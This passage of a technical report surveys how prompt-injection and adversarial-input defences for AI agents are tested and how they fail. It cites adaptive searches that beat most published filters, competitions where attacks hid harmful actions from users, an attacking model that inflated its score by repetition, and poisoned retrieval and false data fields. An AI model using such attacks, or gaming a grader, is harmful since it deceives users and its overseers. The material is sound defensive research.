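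*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports Success@N, the share of cases in which at least one of N separate attempts works. CAISI recommends reporting a separate rate for each attack goal, because an average gives all goals equal weight even when some are much more harmful. Its five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom.

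### What zero successes can prove

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

If an agent resists all 100 attacks in a test, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once nearly half the time.

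If none of n attacks succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/n. None of the 199 attacks against COBRA on STEER-Bench succeeded, which gives a bound of about 1.5%. The repaired Llama test had only 41 exposed runs, so its bound is about 7%. Ruling out a success rate above 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 trials without a success. AgentDojo's 629 cases amount to fewer than 629 independent trials because they reuse the same 97 tasks and 27 goals.

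These limits apply only to attacks like the ones the tester sampled. A hundred failed attempts give the same 3% limit whether the attack is weak or strong. A real attacker can use an attack the tester never tried, so no number of trials with a fixed set of attacks puts a limit on the worst case.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) shows how much measured robustness depends on the choice of attack. It retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

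For agents, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, limited to 800 queries per case, in which one language model rewrites earlier attempts. A second model reads the agent's response and scores each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no result would give the search almost no guidance.

The table shows attack success on 80 AgentDojo cases with two models. The fixed attack is a template supplied with the benchmark. Benign utility was measured with Gemini 2.5 Pro on all of AgentDojo's user tasks.

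| Defence | Benign utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
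| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls. The other four are learned filters that screen text for attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search got past three of the filters at least 90% of the time and past PIGuard, the most resistant, 71% of the time. However, PIGuard also cut benign utility almost in half.

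The GPT-5 Mini columns show how a weak attack can make a defence look perfect, as also happens with gradient masking in image classifiers. The fixed attack never worked on this model even with no defence, so any defence added to it would have appeared to stop every attempt.

The search received the filters' confidence scores, which a lamp seller would not have. The researchers also left out agents that plan before reading untrusted content, such as CaMeL, because the attacks couldn't succeed against them in most of the chosen cases. The study therefore provides no evidence against such agents.

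*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who gets much less feedback. The attacker learns only how often an injected text succeeded, and the same text has to work for several different user requests. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let 28% of the adapted ones succeed. Of the five defences that kept the fixed attack's success rate near zero on that model, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also withstood the adaptive attack.

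Attacks also worked far more often on test tasks where the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a document or message than on tasks where the user named a specific action. A benchmark made up of precise requests will probably underestimate the risk to people who give open-ended instructions.

CAISI found a similar gap on a single model. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on other workspace tasks, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

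### Human attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* also reports on a competition with $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination while the search ran once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

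*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These percentages are much lower than AgentDojo's, partly because they count every attempt, including bad ones by beginners. If each independent attempt had a constant 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the competition ended, so the participants hadn't run out of ideas.

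The success rate per attempt also depends on the attackers. In the competition for *The Attacker Moves Second*, 9% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash on one task, and 24% succeeded on the same task with the PromptGuard filter added. The filter only blocks text, so it is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, and the difference presumably came from which people took part and how hard they worked.

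Gray Swan's participants could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is reasonable given how much the participants knew, but more skilled attackers could still have achieved higher rates.

Some of the successful attacks transferred between models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A tester who can run only a few attacks would do best to choose ones that beat the most robust models. Such a set quickly becomes outdated, and Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

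### Graders that make mistakes

A person or a program has to decide whether each attack succeeded. A language model can grade thousands of transcripts cheaply, but text that hijacked the agent may also hijack the grader. For this reason, Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed code to grade attacks in AgentDojo.

Model graders make errors even when nobody is attacking them. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) compared two graders with human judgement on 100 runs. Rules that looked for the relevant tool calls agreed with the humans 98% of the time, and a language model agreed 80% of the time. The language model often counted a successful attack as a failure, which makes an agent look safer than it is. It did this when the attack differed slightly from the description, for instance when the agent had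 asked someone for payment information instead of credit card details.

An automated attack can also learn to score well without achieving anything. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacking model that was supposed to make its target output a particular phrase raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This would have counted as progress against the defence while revealing nothing about it, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. Checks written in code can fail too, and human judges had to settle some of the competition's results after AgentDojo's checks had gone wrong.

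Dziemian and colleagues wanted to count an attack as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user, which is hard to check with code alone. In most scenarios, code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's final message for concealment. This limits the effect of fooling the language model, because an attack still doesn't count unless the code finds the harmful action.

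### Few tests of pixels or embeddings

Nearly all these tests inject text. In AgentDojo, an attack is a function that returns text for each place the attacker controls. Gray Swan's computer-use scenarios run on screenshots, but the attacker still plants instructions in sidebars and advertisements. VWA-Adv is an exception because it alters photos, but it has only 200 tasks. A good score on a text benchmark therefore provides hardly any evidence of how an agent would handle a perturbed photo or a passage optimised to mislead its retriever.

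The scoring would need little change, because code that checks which lamp the agent put in the cart works equally well whether the attack used a sentence or a pattern of pixels. Testers lack environments with images and search indexes that an attacker can alter, and strong attacks for those environments.

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) comes closer to the lamp seller's situation, although it still uses text. In its running example, a restaurant writes a false platform rating into a field meant for tags, without giving the agent any instruction, and the agent orders there because it believes the rating. The paper also reports most of what a reader needs to judge its defence. The attacker could read the agent's and the defence's reasoning after each failure. Attack success fell from 84.7% to 2.3%, and benign utility was 92.5% with the defence and 90.6% without it.

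### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page names adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Where appropriate, these systems must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them.

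The article sets no maximum attack success rate or perturbation budget, and it prescribes no test. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to publish the system's robustness under attack.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027. An agent that screens job applications could fall into this group, but a shopping agent probably wouldn't.

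The amended Article 113 sets a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. Some of these products may have lighter duties under Article 15, because the amending regulation allows limits on that article where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems qualify.

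## What makes components and agents harder to fool?

Developers can train a component on attacks, add random noise in a way that lets them prove small changes harmless, or have the agent check what it reads before acting on it. These defenses have so far brought only partial gains. The most robust image reader in one 2026 study still lost about two-fifths of its accuracy under a strong attack, and the available proofs cover much smaller changes than those in most published attacks.

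### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower its average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each example. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over training images x and their labels y, and the maximum runs over every perturbation δ within the budget ε. The inner step looks for the worst perturbation, usually with a few rounds of projected gradient descent. The outer step updates the parameters so that the model does better on the perturbed image. Since each update changes the model, the next inner step has to attack it afresh.

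The outer step follows the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image. By Danskin's theorem, this lowers the worst-case loss if the inner step has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, but the loss under attack still fell steadily. The trained network is not proven robust, because projected gradient descent may have missed a worse perturbation.

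Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. A robust classifier has to keep its boundary outside a small box around each training image instead of just separating the images themselves, which takes a more complicated boundary and a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave every image the same label.

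It also costs computing power, since every round of the inner attack needs another pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step about nine times as expensive. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas such as

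loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + C,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but C doesn't. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% at a budget of 8/255. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The best network in the study reached 73.7%, a record at the time.

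Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. The researchers judged that 727 of these no longer fitted their original labels, and without those the network scores 79.5%. If people would get all the other images in the set right, their accuracy on the whole set would also be about 90%. That figure is rough because it rests on three people and one set of tiny images. Still, the study suggests that more computing alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

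### Why a fixed list of attacks isn't enough

A developer could avoid most of that computation by generating adversarial examples once and adding them to the training data. The model would learn to handle those examples, but they were computed from the old model's gradients. Training changes the gradients, and an attacker can compute new examples on the new model.

Mądry and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained networks only on examples from the fast gradient sign method. With a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations the method produces and had no robustness to projected gradient descent. The same thing happens with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while an adaptive search succeeded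 96% of the time. New adversaries also soon beat the retrained versions of KataGo.

Training a model on adversarial examples protects it mainly against the kinds of change those examples include, even when the attacks are recomputed throughout training, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). A developer therefore has to decide in advance what an attacker may alter.

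### Robust image encoders

Many multimodal models process images with a CLIP encoder, so a robust encoder could protect everything built on it. One approach that takes little compute, used in an encoder called FARE, is to train an already trained encoder briefly on attacks while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Developers can then swap it into an existing model. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead used adversarial training from the start, on a web-scale collection of images and captions. Under attack at 4/255, their encoder, ΔCLIP, labelled 60.0% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 35.4% for FARE and 0% for OpenAI's standard CLIP. On unaltered photos, the figures were 74.8%, 70.8% and 76.6%.

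The paper reports "little-to-no cost" on unaltered images, but that result depends on the test. On ImageNet-A, a harder set of photos, ΔCLIP scored 46.1% and OpenAI's CLIP scored 77.5%. Another standard CLIP model, trained on different data, scored 46.5%, so the training data may explain the gap. ΔCLIP is also larger than FARE and was trained on more images, so its training method may not account for all of its robustness.

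In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested whether such encoders protect a model that answers questions about pictures. They built versions of LLaVA, a small open model, with different encoders, and attacked each version with full access to its parameters and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions.

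| Encoder in LLaVA | Unaltered images | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially pretrained on images and captions | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the rest of the model | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The lamp seller needs one particular wrong caption. With standard CLIP, an attack of 10,000 steps produced the chosen caption almost every time. The attack mostly failed against the two adversarially pretrained versions, although this test used only 25 images.

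Web agents also have to read small text, and robust encoders can be bad at that. On questions about text in pictures, accuracy on unaltered images was 42.9% with standard CLIP, 31.0% with FARE, and 39.0% with the adversarially pretrained encoder. A larger version of that encoder reached 42.3%. Both adversarially pretrained encoders are public, so developers can build on them without repeating the pretraining.

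Adversarial training of the whole model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With standard CLIP, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 54.5% to 36.5% and left accuracy at zero under the strongest attack. Wang and colleagues had also tried this, and their model didn't work at all. A language model probably can't learn much from visual features that an attacker can scramble. Continuing to train the robust encoder in this last stage also made results worse, so Malik and colleagues kept it fixed.

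CLIP's text encoder has the same weakness, which matters for agents that search for images by description. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained that encoder on altered text, and searches then returned the right items more often under attack.

Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image before an ordinary model read it. This raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies. Adversarial images seem to depend on fragile features, since increasing the noise raised the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for the attacked and original images from 0.53 to 0.71. But the protection failed against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, so noise used this way cannot replace a robust encoder.

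### Randomised smoothing

Noise can provide a proof if the system takes a vote over many noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it:

1. Make many copies of the photo, adding fresh normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run f on each copy and count the labels.
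3. Return the most common label.

If f gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change g's answer. Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is about 1.16.

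The proof considers the worst classifier that would still give the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the photo by a distance d toward the boundary lowers the winning share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the share from 99% to 91% at worst, so the vote stays the same. At length 1.16, the share could fall to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about f.

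The system has to estimate p from a sample. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies that all get the same label, the radius rises only to 1.91. Running a model that many times for every product photo would take a lot of computation.

A radius of 1.16 is also small compared with the attacks in earlier sections. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every one by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length

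√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2,

more than ten times the radius. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 1.16 changes each value by less than one of its 255 steps. To certify a length of 12.2 with p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 5.2, which is five times the whole range from black to white and would leave nothing of the picture. The smoothed classifier may still resist some larger perturbations, but the certificate doesn't cover them.

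Adding more noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet in 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of photos as correctly labelled within a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered photos. Within a radius of 3, they certified 12%, with 44% accuracy on unaltered photos.

The guarantee holds for any classifier and any attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but the vote needs a fixed list of labels. Noisy copies of a photo would rarely produce identical captions, so a developer would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether the lamp is brass or plastic.

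### Smoothing a policy

A policy acts many times, and an attacker can choose each perturbation after seeing what the agent has done so far. In 2021, Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended the proof to this case and called the method policy smoothing. The agent adds fresh noise to every observation before choosing an action. If it completes its task in a share p of noisy runs without an attack, then under attack it completes the task in at least a share

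Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

B limits the combined length of all the perturbations in a run, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. If a robot succeeds in 95% of noisy runs, and B and σ are both 0.5, the attacker can't push its success rate below 74%.

This guarantee covers the outcome of a run, so the robot may still make individual mistakes. The attacker must split the perturbation budget across all frames. Over 100 frames, an even split allows a perturbation of length 0.05 in each. A printed patch that changes 50 by 50 pixels by half their range has a length of about 43 in a single frame, more than 80 times the budget for the whole run.

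The proof also assumes that the attacker alters only what the policy observes. The opponent that beat a simulated runner by falling over changed the situation itself, so the certificate wouldn't apply to that attack. And p comes from test runs, so the 74% figure is reliable only to the extent that the test environment matches the real one.

### Limiting the influence of a few documents

For retrieval, a useful guarantee assumes a limit on the number of planted documents instead of on the size of a change. RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) has the language model answer the question from one retrieved passage at a time and then combines the answers. One version keeps only keywords that appear in enough of the answers.

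Suppose the agent retrieves ten passages about a lamp, and an attacker can plant at most two of them. The system keeps a keyword only if at least three answers contain it. Without an attack, "brass" appears in seven answers and "plastic" in none. Two planted passages can replace two genuine ones, which leaves at least five answers with "brass" and at most two with "plastic". The system therefore keeps "brass" and drops "plastic", whatever the attacker writes.

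This works only if the number of malicious passages retrieved stays under a limit, which attackers try to exceed. PoisonedRAG plants five passages for a single question, and ToolFlood fills the entire shortlist. The legitimate passages must also be useful on their own, so a question that needs facts from two articles may not get a good answer. Ten passages require ten runs of the model, plus one more to write the answer.

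ReliabilityRAG, by Shen, Xiang and colleagues, also uses signs of each document's reliability, such as its rank in a web search. It checks which documents contradict one another and keeps the largest set without contradictions, favouring reliable documents. For long lists, it samples small groups of documents and combines their answers. The guarantee again requires a limit on the number of malicious documents, and it depends on recognising contradictions correctly. Search rank is a risky sign of reliability if an attacker has optimised a passage to rank first.

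Neither method helps much when only one source describes something. If the seller wrote the only listing for his lamp, there are no honest sources to outvote it.

### Comparing independent readings

An agent can also check content before using it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, describes checks at every stage of an agent's work, from filters on its inputs to permission gates on its actions. An input filter can catch a false claim before the agent bases a plan on it.

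The simplest check is to have two models read the same photo and stop if they disagree. But if an altered photo fools each model 80% of the time, about the rate Nie and colleagues achieved on several commercial models, both are wrong at least 60% of the time, regardless of how their errors are related. The check fails when both give the same wrong description, which is likely if the attack was designed to produce that description. A second source, such as the manufacturer's specification, gives better protection than a second model, provided the seller didn't write it. That rules out the description beside the photo.

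Agreement between retrieved documents can be a sign of an attack. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called TRACE, which uses gradients to find the words in each retrieved document that most influence the start of the model's answer. It raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several documents and pass a second check. In its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly every model tested. On three of the models, it took 1 to 9 seconds per question.

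With a more balanced setting, TRACE raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three honest documents supported the right answer. RobustRAG would count that agreement in favour of the answer. TRACE can't distinguish honest agreement from a coordinated lie, and it would miss an attacker who needs only one passage, because there would be no repetition. A TRACE alarm is therefore a better reason to investigate an answer than to reject it.

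### Checking where a claim came from

PIPES, which Kariyappa and colleagues introduced in August 2026, checks whether the author of a piece of text is entitled to make the claim in it. In the example of the restaurant with a false rating in its tags field, a guardrail that reviews the agent's actions approves the order, because the user asked for the restaurant with the best rating.

PIPES screens each tool's response before the agent reads it. For structured data, a developer writes a contract for each field, stating what it should contain and who controls it. Ordinary code checks numbers and fixed options, which PIPES then treats as trusted facts. A language model reads the free text and reports any field that goes beyond what it should contain or contradicts a more authoritative source. For example, a tags field may describe the food but can't set the platform's rating.

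An email can be about anything, so a fixed contract would rule out little. PIPES instead bases its checks on why the agent opened the email. If the agent went to the inbox for a login code from GitHub, the screening model checks for a code sent by GitHub. In the tests, PIPES removed every field or message that failed a check, but a developer could have it show a warning or ask the user instead.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested 195 attacks in six groups of tasks. The attacker, a language model, had ten attempts at each attack and used the agent's and the defence's reasoning to adapt its text. The table gives unweighted averages over the six groups.

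| Defence | Gemma 4: attack success | Gemma 4: benign utility | GPT-5.6 Luna: attack success | GPT-5.6 Luna: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Review of each action | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% | 76.2% |
| PromptArmor | 33.7% | 91.2% | 10.7% | 83.6% |
| DRIFT | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% | 79.5% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 86.5% |

PromptArmor removes text that looks like an injected instruction, and DRIFT combines similar filtering with limits on the agent's plan. PIPES did better than both, and any loss of utility was too small to detect. The largest drop in any group was five points, or one task out of 20, and the higher averages may also be due to chance. PIPES adds a model call for each response it screens, and someone has to supply the contracts, which Kariyappa and colleagues generated from documentation and sample data.

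The attacker had plenty of information but limited strength. It ran on Gemma 4, the same 31-billion-parameter model that did the screening, and had only ten attempts, compared with 800 queries for the search in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A stronger attacker might find claims that seem to belong in their field.

PIPES also checks whether a source has the authority to make a claim, not whether the claim is true. The lamp seller is the proper source for his lamp's material, so "solid brass" in his description breaks no rule unless a more trusted source contradicts it. The tests didn't include altered photos either.

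### What each approach guarantees

| Approach | Guarantee | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | Some accuracy, and often 5 to 10 times the training compute | Larger changes and other kinds of change |
| Randomised smoothing | The label stays the same within a radius | Accuracy, and many runs per input | Most published image attacks, and free-text outputs |
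| Policy smoothing | A minimum success rate within a total budget | Performance under constant noise | Printed patches, and changes to the real scene |
| RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG | The answer withstands a few malicious documents | Extra model runs or contradiction checks | Flooded shortlists, and facts with only one source |
| TRACE | None | False alarms when honest sources agree | A single planted passage |
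| PIPES | None | Field contracts, and a model call per screened response | False claims within the author's role |

Limits on planned actions, as in COBRA, complement all of these, because they restrict the damage after a component has been fooled.

A certificate for one component can protect the whole agent. If no permitted change to the photo can alter the image reader's output, every later component receives exactly what it would have received without the attack. High robust accuracy doesn't guarantee this for any particular photo. But the certificate protects the agent only if the agent receives the photo through the image reader alone. If the policy also looks at a screenshot of the page, the seller can attack the policy through the screenshot, which the certificate doesn't cover.
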